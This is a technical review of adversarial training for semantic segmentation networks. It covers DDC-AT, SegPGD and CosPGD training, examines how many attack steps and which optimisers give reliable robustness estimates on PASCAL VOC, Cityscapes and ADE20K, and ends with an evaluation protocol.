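Adversarial training runs an attack for every weight update, so the attack has to be short. Early attempts to train segmentation networks this way also predate most of the reweighted losses. One of them, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), trained one copy of a Cityscapes network on perturbations computed for single images and another on perturbations shared by several images. The two copies did about equally well on clean images, and each was more robust than the other to the kind of perturbation it had trained on.

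*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2021; first posted in March 2020) was the first extended study of adversarial training for segmentation. Earlier work on defending segmentation networks had used other methods. One group proposed detecting attacked regions and, according to Croce and colleagues, considered adversarial training hard to adapt to segmentation. Xu and colleagues object that a network that only detects an attack still outputs the wrong label map. They wanted correct labels on attacked images and good accuracy on clean ones, without extra training data or parameters.

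### A baseline that is half adversarial

The baseline, called standard adversarial training, follows the min-max form of Mądry and colleagues except that only half of each batch is adversarial. The attack is the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. It takes three steps on the cross-entropy loss within ε = 0.03, or 7.65 colour levels, which is practically the usual 8/255.

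For a batch of $b$ images, the program computes a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image. It then keeps the clean version of the first half and the perturbed version of the second half, and minimises

$$L_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{b}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{b/2} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=b/2+1}^{b} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\Big].$$

Halmosi and colleagues give a batch size of 16 for these networks, so each update uses eight clean images and adversarial versions of eight other images.

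Xu and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial examples in each batch to protect clean accuracy, and they note that the same approach had helped scale adversarial training to large image classifiers. Gu and colleagues split their batches in the same way when they trained with SegPGD, and the training objective in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) also combines a clean loss with an adversarial one. Later work found that the share of adversarial examples has a large effect on robustness.

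### Pixels that change class under attack

Even with half of each batch clean, adversarial training made it harder for the network to learn clean images, as it does in classification. Xu and colleagues trace the difficulty to particular pixels. Let $\hat y_i(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for pixel $i$ of image $x$. A pixel has the "boundary property" if the attack changes this prediction:

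$$\hat y_i(x) \neq \hat y_i(x+\delta).$$

The boundary here is between two classes in the network's output, not the outline of an object. If a small perturbation changes a pixel's predicted class, the pixel was probably close to this boundary. A pixel whose prediction stays the same is probably far from it and can be called stable.

This definition does not use the correct label. A dog pixel that the network classifies as sofa both before and after the attack counts as stable. Whether a pixel is stable also depends on the attack. If training uses a three-step attack, a pixel whose predicted class would change only at the tenth step still counts as stable.

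The clean and perturbed versions of a stable pixel produce similar outputs, so one set of weights can learn both without much conflict. For a boundary pixel, the outputs differ widely even though the correct label is the same. Xu and colleagues argue that sending both versions through the same output layers from the start makes learning difficult. Their method, divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), trains on the two versions separately until their predictions agree.

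### Three branches on one backbone

DDC-AT adds two branches to the network during training. All three branches read the features of the same backbone.

| Branch | Output for each pixel | Pixels meant for it | Kept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | K class scores | all adversarial pixels and stable clean pixels | yes |
| Auxiliary | K class scores | clean boundary pixels | no |
| Mask | two scores, one for each of the other branches | all pixels | no |

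The mask branch decides which of the other two supplies the prediction. Its output for pixel $i$ becomes a number $m_i$, which is 1 for the auxiliary branch and 0 for the main branch. The combined output is then

$$u_i = m_i\,u_i^{\text{aux}} + (1-m_i)\,u_i^{\text{main}}.$$

The mask branch needs correct answers to learn from. No person has to supply them, because the training program derives them by comparing predictions:

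1. It runs the clean image through the three branches and reads a class for each pixel from the combined output.
2. It computes an adversarial version of the image by raising the loss of the main branch alone.
3. It runs the adversarial image through the three branches and reads the classes from the combined output again.
4. It gives each pixel of the clean image the mask label $M_i = 1$ if the two classes differ and $M_i = 0$ if they agree.
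5. It gives every pixel of the adversarial image the mask label 0.

The baseline computes perturbed versions of the first eight images but does not use them. DDC-AT uses them for the comparison in step 4, although the network does not train on them in that update.

### The three losses

The main and auxiliary branches each have a cross-entropy loss, restricted to the pixels that the mask branch sends them. With $p^{\text{main}}$ and $p^{\text{aux}}$ for their class probabilities, and $r_i$ for the two probabilities from the mask branch, the losses for an image of $N$ pixels are

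$$L_{\text{main}} = \frac1N\sum_{i}(1-m_i)\big(-\log p^{\text{main}}_{i,y_i}\big),$$

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \frac1N\sum_{i} m_i\big(-\log p^{\text{aux}}_{i,y_i}\big),$$

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac1N\sum_{i} -\log r_{i,M_i}.$$

Xu and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the total loss is the sum of the two class losses and the mask loss. In practice, the program makes two updates per batch. The first uses the class losses to update the backbone, the main branch and the auxiliary branch. The second uses the mask loss to update the backbone and the mask branch.

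Each $m_i$ is either 0 or 1, so every pixel enters exactly one of the two class losses. The two losses add up to the ordinary cross-entropy of the combined output, with every pixel weighted equally. Unlike attacks that reweight pixels, DDC-AT changes only which output layers each pixel helps to train, and every pixel still trains the shared backbone.

The class losses also use the mask branch's prediction $m_i$, not the label $M_i$, so some pixels will go to the wrong branch until the mask branch has learned its task. If the mask branch predicted 0 everywhere, the auxiliary loss would be zero and the class losses would reduce to the baseline.

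### One boundary pixel through training

In a made-up example, an image shows a dog lying on a sofa. Early in training, the main branch gives a clean pixel on the dog's ear probabilities of 0.55 for dog and 0.40 for sofa. Three steps of BIM change the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.75. This changes the predicted class from dog to sofa, so the pixel gets the mask label 1.

In the baseline, the same output layers would train on both versions of the pixel, with a loss of 0.60 for the clean one and 1.61 for the perturbed one. In DDC-AT, the mask branch learns to flag this pixel and others like it. The next time the image is in the clean half of a batch, $m_i$ is 1 and the pixel trains the auxiliary branch instead of the main branch's output layers. When the image is in the adversarial half, the perturbed pixel trains the main branch, with dog as the correct label.

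Some epochs later, the auxiliary branch gives the clean pixel a probability of 0.80 for dog. The main branch now gives the perturbed pixel 0.50 for dog and 0.45 for sofa. Both predictions are dog, so the mask label drops to 0. Once the mask branch has learned to predict the new label, the clean pixel trains the main branch as well. If the attack changes the pixel's predicted class again, the label returns to 1 and the clean pixel can move back to the auxiliary branch.

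Xu and colleagues' algorithm implies that the dog pixel moves back mainly because the main branch has improved against three steps of BIM. Adversarial pixels always have the mask label 0, so a trained mask branch sends them to the main branch. Step 4 then compares the auxiliary branch's prediction on the clean pixel with the main branch's prediction on the perturbed one. The attack never targets the auxiliary branch, and the comparison provides little evidence of how that branch would respond to a perturbed pixel. This differs slightly from the paper's description of the migration, in which a pixel becomes robust in the auxiliary branch and then moves over.

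Xu and colleagues report that by the end of training, the mask branch assigns almost all pixels to the main branch, whose predictions then nearly match the combined output. They can therefore delete the other two branches, leaving a network with the same size and speed as an ordinary PSPNet or DeepLabv3. Since the class losses become those of the baseline when the mask is all zeros, DDC-AT amounts to a schedule that makes the baseline easier to reach. It keeps the difficult clean pixels out of the main branch at first, then moves them there as the predictions come to agree.

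However, a nearly empty mask is weak evidence that the boundary pixels have disappeared. Half of the images in each batch are adversarial, and their mask labels are all 0. If 20% of the pixels in the clean images were boundary pixels, only 10% of all mask labels would be 1, so a mask branch that always predicted 0 would be right 90% of the time.

### The original results

Xu and colleagues tested PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, with attacks of two to six steps. For PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, DDC-AT reached a mIoU of 76.0% on clean images and 33.8% under six attack steps, compared with 74.3% and 27.9% for the baseline. On Cityscapes, the six-step mIoU was 28.7% with DDC-AT and 25.8% with the baseline. They also reported that DDC-AT improved robustness to perturbations computed on other networks, and that it defended better than earlier methods based on multitask learning or on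 teacher and student networks.

Halmosi and colleagues found that the DDC-AT evaluation cuts each image into overlapping tiles, attacks the tiles, and averages the predictions where they overlap, which improves the labels much as a small ensemble would. For clean images only, it also averages the prediction with that for a mirrored copy, which raises the clean score considerably. Part of the fall from 76.0% on clean images to 33.8% on attacked images may therefore come from dropping the mirrored copy. The comparison of DDC-AT with its baseline is safer because both were evaluated the same way.

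The clean advantage can be checked without these aids. Halmosi and colleagues ran the released networks on whole images, with no tiles and no mirroring, and obtained these values of clean mIoU:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Half-adversarial baseline | DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 68.9% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| DeepLabv3, PASCAL VOC | 68.8% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 66.3% | 61.9% | 63.9% |
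| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 67.0% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

DDC-AT beats the baseline in all four cases, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the smaller gaps could be chance, but because all four favor DDC-AT, they are fair support for the claim that the division makes clean images easier to learn. DDC-AT still scores 1.3 to 3.0 points below ordinary training.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the attacks were so short. Xu and colleagues said that the scores settle by six steps, but the test script in the released code, JIA-Lab-research's *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, takes only two steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 0.03. An attack that starts from the clean image, as BIM does, can then change a colour value by at most 0.02, or about five levels, so it cannot use the last third of the radius.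 Three steps of that size can just reach the limit, with none left to correct an early mistake, and six leave only a little room for correction.

Xu and colleagues also ran an ablation comparing their division of the pixels with alternatives. This can show which assignment of pixels to branches trains best under the attacks tested, but not under stronger ones.

### What the division leaves unchanged

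DDC-AT changes only the minimization in the min-max problem. It sends every perturbed pixel to the main branch, where the baseline would send it to its single output. As in the baseline, the perturbations come from three steps of BIM on the plain cross-entropy loss, and perturbed images make up half of each batch.

The division could nevertheless help against the attack used in training. If the difficult clean pixels are kept out of the main branch at first, that branch can fit the perturbed pixels better, and the backbone may learn features that suit both. This would explain the gain of 5.9 points under a six-step attack on PASCAL VOC. But even if the network fits three-step perturbations better, it has not been trained on the perturbations that a longer attack would find.

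Gu and colleagues note that a classifier trained on ordinary single-step attacks is robust only to single-step attacks, partly because of gradient masking. Three steps are better than one, but a network trained on three-step BIM could overfit in the same way, and BIM lacks the random start that researchers had introduced to get around gradient masking. The mask labels don't prevent this either. If the network learns to make three steps of BIM ineffective by any means, its clean and adversarial predictions agree, and the pixels move to the main branch as though they were safe.

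Replacing BIM with a much stronger attack would not be a simple fix, because the division relies on an attack that changes the prediction at only some pixels. Xu and colleagues say that in segmentation, part of each image normally keeps its prediction under attack. That holds for weak attacks, but an attack that changed the prediction at every pixel would give every clean pixel the mask label 1. Once the mask branch had learned those labels, all clean pixels would go to the auxiliary branch. The main branch, the only one kept after training, would then learn from adversarial images alone. Clean pixels would return to it only as the network learned to withstand the stronger attack.

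Halmosi and colleagues later ran their ensemble of ten attacks on the four released DDC-AT networks and found no robustness in any of them.

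## How many attack steps does a reliable estimate need?

The DDC-AT networks looked robust at first partly because their original test stopped at six attack steps. Xu and colleagues justified stopping there by reporting that mIoU on PASCAL VOC changes by no more than 2.5 points when the attack runs for 10 or 20 steps instead. They concluded that the scores had converged and treated the settled value as a lower bound on performance under attack. Any robust score is actually an upper bound, but six steps would have been a sensible way to save computation if the scores had converged.

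The paper's own figures give reason to doubt the claim. The DDC-AT PSPNet scored 75.6% after two attack steps, 47.9% after four and 33.8% after six. It lost 14 points in the last two steps, so the claim would be true only if the score stopped falling almost immediately after that. The claim is safe only for the ordinarily trained network, which scored 5.4% after six steps and so could not lose much more.

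### Longer attacks on the same networks

Gu and colleagues ran PGD attacks of up to 100 steps on the released DDC-AT networks and on networks they had trained themselves with PGD3-AT and PGD7-AT. The table gives the mIoU (%) of the PSPNet versions at a radius of 8/255.

| Training and dataset | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PASCAL VOC | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
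| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 28.5 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 10.5 |
| PGD3-AT, PASCAL VOC | 20.0 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| PGD7-AT, PASCAL VOC | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary, Cityscapes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| DDC-AT, Cityscapes | 24.4 | 20.9 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| PGD3-AT, Cityscapes | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| PGD7-AT, Cityscapes | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |

The second row refutes the convergence claim. If the scores at 10 and 20 steps were both within 2.5 points of the six-step score, they could differ by at most five points, but they differ by 9.4. This comparison uses only one network and one attack program. Comparing 33.8% at six steps directly with 28.5% at ten would be riskier, because the first figure is an average over two training runs with a standard deviation of 4.0, and because BIM starts from the clean image and PGD from the image with random noise added. Neither paper explains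 why Xu and colleagues saw so little change.

Short attacks also put the networks in the wrong order. On PASCAL VOC, DDC-AT leads PGD3-AT by 8.4 points after 10 steps, but it is behind after 40 and trails by 3.4 points after 100. On Cityscapes, PGD3-AT leads DDC-AT after 10 steps and trails it by nine points after 100. The clearest case is PGD3-AT against PGD7-AT on Cityscapes. PGD3-AT scores slightly higher after 10 steps, at 28.8% against 26.0%, but far lower after 100, at 4.0% against 22.8%.

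The PGD3-AT network's score on Cityscapes falls further than any other in the table as the number of attack steps increases. It scored 57.5% under single-step FGSM. Its score was already low at 40 steps and fell by more than half again by 100, so the last measurement does not show where the decline ends.

With the step size of 0.01 and radius of 0.03 that Gu and colleagues used, a colour value needs six steps to cross from one limit to the other. A reliable estimate needs more steps than that, partly because the best position for each value depends on hundreds of thousands of others, which also change at every step. A value that has reached the limit may have to move back once its surroundings have changed, and that move changes the gradient for its neighbours.

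### Why a flat curve proves little

PGD7-AT on Cityscapes loses only 3.2 points between 10 and 100 steps, but this does not establish that its true robust mIoU is close to 22.8%. The curve may flatten because no worse perturbation exists within the radius, or because this particular attack has stopped finding worse ones. PGD can stall because a fixed step size makes perturbation values jump back and forth across their best position. The attack may also keep raising cross-entropy at pixels that are already misclassified, or the network may mask its gradients. In all these cases, the curve would stay flat even after a thousand more steps of the same attack.

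Such a false floor appeared on Cityscapes. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked six PSPNets with several methods at 120 steps each. One method, CIRA+, maximises the average of the usual cross-entropy and the cosine similarity between the backbone's features and a random vector. The second term pulls the features in an arbitrary direction. The table gives the mIoU in per cent for the five adversarially trained networks.

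| Adversarial training | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | Projected Adam, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD3-AT, all examples adversarial | 19.0 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| CIRA+ with 3 steps, all adversarial | 18.4 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| CIRA+ with 2 steps, all adversarial | 17.5 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| Released baseline, half adversarial | 25.8 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 0.7 |
| Released DDC-AT, half adversarial | 28.7 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 0.5 |

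On the released DDC-AT network, 120 steps of PGD reduced the score to 14.3%, while CIRA+ reduced it to 0.5% with the same number of steps. The PGD result was close to the 13.0% that Gu and colleagues found with 100 steps. Because the two groups used separate programs, a reader could easily have taken their agreement as evidence that the score could go no lower.

Halmosi and Jelasity conclude that many steps are essential, and the first three rows support this. Going from six to 120 steps lowered these networks' scores by 7 to 11 points. It also widened the gap between the two networks trained with CIRA+ from one point to almost five. The last two rows are weaker evidence. Their six-step scores match the averages published by Xu and colleagues to the decimal, so they probably come from that paper rather than from a new attack on the same network. The experiment also used only two step counts,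 so it shows that six steps are too few but not how many are enough.

The released half-adversarial baseline withstands PGD better than the network trained only on adversarial examples, although it saw half as many of them. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that mixing in clean images teaches a network to obstruct PGD in particular. This hypothesis is still speculative, as they acknowledge, but it is a reason for caution about PGD7-AT, which Gu and colleagues also trained on half-adversarial batches. PGD7-AT did withstand their reweighted attack with 100 steps better than PGD3-AT, losing less than a point on PASCAL VOC (from 17.0% to 16.2%) where PGD3-AT lost four. However, they did not publish the trained networks, so other groups could not test them with CIRA+ or other attacks. The 22.8% on Cityscapes is therefore a bound from one attack, even if the curve leading to it is flat.

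### Step sizes that adapt

The size of each step matters as well as the number. Large steps cover the perturbation radius quickly but cannot converge, while small steps may never reach the edge of the radius. For their comparisons, Croce and colleagues ran a small search and chose a step size of 0.005 for plain PGD at a radius of 8/255, half the size Gu and colleagues used. No single size suits both the beginning and the end of an attack, so two common optimisers change it during the run.

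APGD, an attack designed for classifiers, starts with large steps and checks the loss at set intervals. If the loss has not risen often enough since the last check, APGD halves the step and returns to the best perturbation found so far. This rule works only if the loss rises as the attack progresses, but a masked loss drops whenever a pixel becomes misclassified and leaves the sum. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

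Projected Adam adjusts the step separately for each colour value. With $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

and moves the perturbation by

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\eta}\right),$$

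where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips to the radius as in PGD and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient for a colour value keeps its sign and size, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and the value moves by almost the full step α. If the sign keeps changing, the terms in $m_t$ cancel and the value nearly stops. In the AMSGrad variant that Halmosi and colleagues use, $\hat v_t$ is the largest $v$ so far, so a spell of small gradients cannot inflate the step again. They run it for 200 steps with α = 2/255.

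On its own, this adaptation helped little in Halmosi and Jelasity's experiments. With the same cross-entropy loss and 120 steps, projected Adam lowered the mIoU of the five networks by at most 1.3 points more than PGD did, and it was slightly less effective than PGD on the released baseline. A better step rule therefore does not fix an attack whose loss leads it in the wrong direction.

### Shrinking the radius

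A larger gain came from letting the attack start outside the permitted radius. Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks at a fixed radius sometimes got stuck, whatever loss they used. Raising the radius eventually reduced accuracy to zero, so they concluded that the gradients were informative and the search was at fault. They therefore ran 90, 90 and 120 steps at radii of 2ε, 1.5ε and ε, a ratio of 3:3:4. For ε = 8/255, the three radii are 16/255, 12/255 and 8/255.

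Each time the radius changes, the program clips the perturbation to the new limit and continues from there. A pixel value that rose from 128 to 144 in the first phase drops to 140 and later to 136. Clipping shrinks the changes but keeps their direction, so the attack enters the final phase with a pattern that was very damaging at twice the radius. The last 120 steps recover the effectiveness lost to clipping.

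Croce and colleagues tested the schedule by attacking a UPerNet with a robust initialisation on PASCAL VOC. They compared 300 steps of APGD with the shrinking radius against two alternatives with the same budget at a fixed radius, one a single run of 300 steps and the other three random restarts of 100 steps each. The shrinking radius gave the lowest accuracy for almost every loss and the lowest mIoU for every loss, with the largest gains at 12/255. It also strengthened the combined result of the three losses, so its gains did not merely duplicate what another loss had already found.

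Restarts are common in classifier testing, but they perform poorly in segmentation. They help against a classifier because the attack succeeds fully if any one start flips the single label. In segmentation, a new start discards the thousands of pixels that the previous run had already flipped, and the attack must flip most of them again before it can improve on that run. Croce and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but it fits their result.

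The optimiser can matter more than a large increase in steps. With 300 steps in both cases, switching from plain PGD to APGD with the shrinking radius lowered accuracy under the CosPGD loss at 12/255 by 22 points. The two results come from separately trained networks of the same type, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Under this schedule, the perturbation may exceed the permitted radius during the first 180 of 300 steps, so the intermediate scores are not valid results. Plotting scores against the number of steps therefore requires a separate three-phase run for each point. SegPGD also needs a separate run for each point, because its weights depend on the planned number of steps.

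### Three hundred steps or five hundred?

Croce and colleagues ran this test on the same UPerNet with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps for each of their three losses and kept the most damaging result. Accuracy and mIoU fell substantially between 50 and 300 steps. From 300 to 500 steps, they fell by only about 0.1 points at both 8/255 and 12/255.

Croce's *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation* gives the results at smaller step counts only as a chart in its supplement. At 8/255, the chart's accuracy axis ends at 76% and its mIoU axis at 42%. The scores after 300 steps are 71.7% and 34.6%, so the shorter attacks on the chart overestimate accuracy by at most 4.3 points and mIoU by at most 7.4. Even 50 steps of this attack come much closer to its final result than 20 steps of PGD came on DDC-AT.

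A change of 0.1 points is also too small to distinguish from chance. When Croce and colleagues repeated the 300-step attack with three random seeds, the combined scores varied with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points.

Even so, an attack can plateau at 300 steps without having found the worst perturbation. If every loss had led to the worst perturbation for every image, combining two of them would not lower accuracy further. On this network at 8/255, the best single loss left 73.9% of pixels correct, the best pair 72.2% and all three 71.7%. Adding a second loss therefore lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for 300 additional steps, while running each of the three losses for 200 more steps, 600 in all, lowered it by 0.1. Past 300 steps, extra computing time is better used on a different loss than on more steps with the same one.

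### Cityscapes and ADE20K

On Cityscapes, Gu and colleagues plotted scores under plain PGD from 10 to 100 steps, and Halmosi and Jelasity took measurements at six and 120. Both sets of results show that ten steps are far too few. Even about 100 steps of PGD are not enough for networks trained on half-adversarial batches, because PGD3-AT's score was still falling at that point and DDC-AT's had levelled off too high. For the stronger attacks, Halmosi and colleagues tested only one step count each, 200 for projected Adam and 300 for APGD with the shrinking radius. The best supported choice on Cityscapes is therefore also 300 steps of APGD with the shrinking radius, but the evidence that the score levels off there comes from PASCAL VOC.

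This body of work has no such curves for ADE20K. Croce and colleagues attacked their ADE20K networks with 300 steps per loss, as did the later comparison of six losses. Carrying the number over from PASCAL VOC is reasonable, since the crops are similar in size and the training method is the same. It is still an assumption, because the larger number of classes could make the attack either easier or slower to converge.

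Comparing single attacks with combined ones gives a rough check. On the robust UPerNet for ADE20K, combining three losses lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 55.5% at 4/255 and from 28.5% to 26.4% at 8/255. A single 300-step attack at 8/255 therefore overestimates accuracy by at least 2.1 points, about as much as on PASCAL VOC. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether 500 or 1,000 steps would lower accuracy further.

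### The cost of a test

Each attack step needs one gradient computation per image, so the total for a test is the number of images times the number of steps times the number of losses. The table gives this total for the full validation sets.

| Attack | PASCAL VOC (1,449 images) | Cityscapes (500 images) | ADE20K (2,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 8,694 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 100 steps | 144,900 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
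| 300 steps | 434,700 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| 300 steps, three losses | 1,304,100 | 450,000 | 1,800,000 |
| The same at three radii | 3,912,300 | 1,350,000 | 5,400,000 |

Cityscapes seems to need little compute here only because its validation set is small. Halmosi and colleagues attack its images at 1,024 by 512 pixels, twice the area of an ADE20K crop, and full-resolution images would have eight times the area of that crop. Attacking overlapping tiles, as Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues do, multiplies the count by the number of tiles.

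Testing can take more computation than training. Croce and colleagues trained their PASCAL VOC networks on 8,498 images for 50 epochs, with five attack steps per update. If the update counts as a sixth gradient computation for each image, training took about 2.5 million gradient computations. A test with three losses at one radius takes about half as many, and a test at three radii takes over one and a half times as many. On ADE20K, where training runs for 128 epochs on 20,210 images, training takes 15.5 million, and a test at three radii takes about a third of that. This helps explain why researchers limit the number of attack steps, particularly when they want to compare many networks.

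### Single-step tests in 2025

Some researchers still use only one attack step. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) tried to make networks rely on shape instead of texture. They trained the networks on street scenes whose surfaces they had repainted in the style of random paintings, sometimes with a different style in each of several regions. To measure adversarial robustness, they used only FGSM, a one-step attack, at strengths from 2 to 32, and divided the accuracy under attack by the clean accuracy. By this measure, training on the repainted images raised robustness by up to 58% when the attack only had to cause errors, and by up to 61% when it aimed at the least likely class.

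Gu and colleagues' results show how little such a test can establish. Their ordinarily trained Cityscapes PSPNet kept 59% of its clean mIoU under FGSM but only about 1% under ten steps of PGD. The PGD3-AT version kept 81% under FGSM and 6% under 100 steps. A training method can thus produce a large gain against a single-step attack and none against an attack with many steps. The networks of Hamscher and colleagues may well be harder to fool in one step, and the paper also tests them on blur, noise and low contrast, where the number of attack steps is irrelevant. But the FGSM results alone do not support the paper's more general claim of robustness to adversarial attacks.

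### A protocol

Short attacks are still useful for rejecting a defence. If 20 steps bring a network's score close to zero, nobody needs to run 300. They cannot confirm a defence, and for that purpose the experiments support a longer procedure at radii around 8/255:

1. Run APGD for 300 steps per image with the shrinking radius. Restarts at a fixed radius are a poorer use of the same budget.
2. Repeat the attack with at least one other loss, and keep the more damaging result for each image. Masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon were the best pair for pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC. The class-balanced loss should join them if mIoU is the score of interest.
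3. Repeat the whole attack with 100 and 500 steps, as separate runs, and publish all three scores. If the score changes between 300 and 500 steps by more than it does between random seeds, increase the count. For Cityscapes and ADE20K, where no published curve covers these attacks, this step is essential. A random subset of the images can reduce its cost.
4. Raise the radius until accuracy reaches zero. If it levels off well above zero, the gradients are probably misleading the attack, and the scores at smaller radii mean little.
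5. Add an attack that works differently, such as projected Adam on the backbone's features together with the output. This matters most for networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, where PGD stopped at 14% and CIRA+ went on to 0.5%.
6. State the loss, the optimiser, the step size, the number of steps and any tiling next to the score, and call the score an upper bound.

Even this procedure relies entirely on gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that their attack can overestimate the robustness of a network that masks its gradients, because it lacks the gradient-free component included in standard tests of classifiers. They consider masking unlikely after adversarial training, but the half-adversarial networks on Cityscapes are a reason not to assume this.

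## Does training against a pixel-weighted attack make networks more robust?

Each attack step adds computation, so adversarial training uses only a few per weight update. Gu and colleagues hoped to make those steps more effective by changing the attack's loss. Their attack, SegPGD, gives correctly labelled pixels more weight than wrong ones and does more damage than PGD in the same number of steps. A network trained on its perturbations should then become more robust without extra computation. Three later attacks, CosPGD, RP-PGD and EroSeg, are based on the same expectation.

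### SegPGD inside the training loop

SegPGD-AT keeps the half-adversarial batches of the DDC-AT baseline but runs SegPGD on the second half. It minimises

$$L(\theta, X_1, Y_1) + L(\theta, X_2+\delta_{\text{Seg}}, Y_2),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The pixel weights appear only in the attack, and the training loss counts every pixel equally. With three attack steps, SegPGD's schedule gives correct pixels the weights 1, 5/6 and 2/3, and wrong pixels 0, 1/6 and 1/3. The number of gradient computations is the same as for PGD3-AT.

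Training against a pixel-weighted attack departs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, in which the attacker raises the same loss that the trainer lowers. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.001 at one pixel and 0.9 at another, while a second perturbation leaves it with 0.3 at both, where a different class is more probable. The first gives a total loss of 7.0 and one misclassified pixel, and the second gives a total loss of 2.4 and two misclassified pixels. PGD favours the first, while SegPGD tends to favour the second. Training on the first corrects one pixel strongly and the other hardly at all, while training on the second corrects both with a weight of about 0.7.

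The mismatch is defensible. A pixel can be wrong only if its right class has a probability of at most one half, and then its loss is at least log 2. For any image, therefore,

$$\text{share of wrong pixels} \;\le\; \frac{L}{\log 2}.$$

Lowering cross-entropy on an image with many wrong pixels does limit their number, but only for the perturbation that the attack happened to find.

Gu and colleagues tested the trained networks with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 and obtained these values of mIoU (%):

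| Network and dataset | DDC-AT | PGD3-AT | SegPGD3-AT | PGD7-AT | SegPGD7-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 13.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 14.8 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 |
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 10.5 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 19.2 |
| DeepLabv3, PASCAL VOC | 8.6 | 16.9 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 23.1 |

SegPGD-AT beats PGD-AT in all eight comparisons. The largest gain, from 4.0% to 13.0% with three attack steps, overstates the benefit of pixel weighting because PGD3-AT was an unusually weak baseline on that network. DDC-AT also reached 13.0% there with three steps of an unweighted attack. With seven steps, the gain from SegPGD-AT on the same network shrinks to 0.3 points.

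Adding attack steps helped more than weighting the pixels did. Going from three to seven steps of plain PGD raised the PSPNet's score on Cityscapes by almost 19 points, while switching to SegPGD at three steps raised it by 9. Adding steps was also the better change for the other three networks. However, when half of each batch is attacked, seven-step training takes about 1.8 times the computation of three-step training.

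Gu and colleagues averaged two training runs for each of their own figures and did not report the spread. Six of the eight gains are about four points or less, no more than the standard deviation of DDC-AT's six-step score. Still, chance is unlikely to explain eight gains out of eight.

Under 100 steps of SegPGD on Cityscapes, the PSPNet trained with SegPGD7-AT scores 22.5% and the one trained with PGD7-AT scores 17.0%, a much wider gap than under PGD. The weighted training may have produced real robustness that the PGD test didn't measure, or it may have fitted the network to the attack used in training. On PASCAL VOC, the gap narrows from 2.3 points under PGD to 0.8 under SegPGD.

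Gu and colleagues also computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another. On PASCAL VOC, PGD100 perturbations computed on a PGD3-AT PSPNet lowered the SegPGD3-AT DeepLabv3 to 16.9%, whereas PGD100 run directly on that DeepLabv3 lowered it only to 18.2%. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should do at least as well as one that uses another network's. The direct attack therefore missed more damaging perturbations, and the difference is about as large as the 1.3 points that SegPGD3-AT gains over PGD3-AT there.

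### CosPGD-AT: a large gain on one network and none on another

In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) tested whether the smooth pixel weights of their attack also help in training. They trained a DeepLabv3 and a UNet on PASCAL VOC, with three attack steps on half of each batch. A UNet passes fine detail from early layers directly to late ones. The table gives the mIoU (%) under CosPGD.

| Training attack | UNet, 3 steps | UNet, 100 steps | DeepLabv3, 3 steps | DeepLabv3, 100 steps |
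|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.23 | 6.29 | 20.56 | 13.07 |
| SegPGD | 31.53 | 7.28 | 21.87 | 12.78 |
| CosPGD | 47.07 | 30.55 | 22.14 | 13.05 |

Under a 100-step attack, the UNet trained with CosPGD scores 24 points higher than the one trained with PGD. For DeepLabv3, CosPGD training adds 1.6 points under a three-step attack, the length used in training, and nothing under a 100-step attack. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that CosPGD training substantially outperforms the other methods, but only the UNet results support this.

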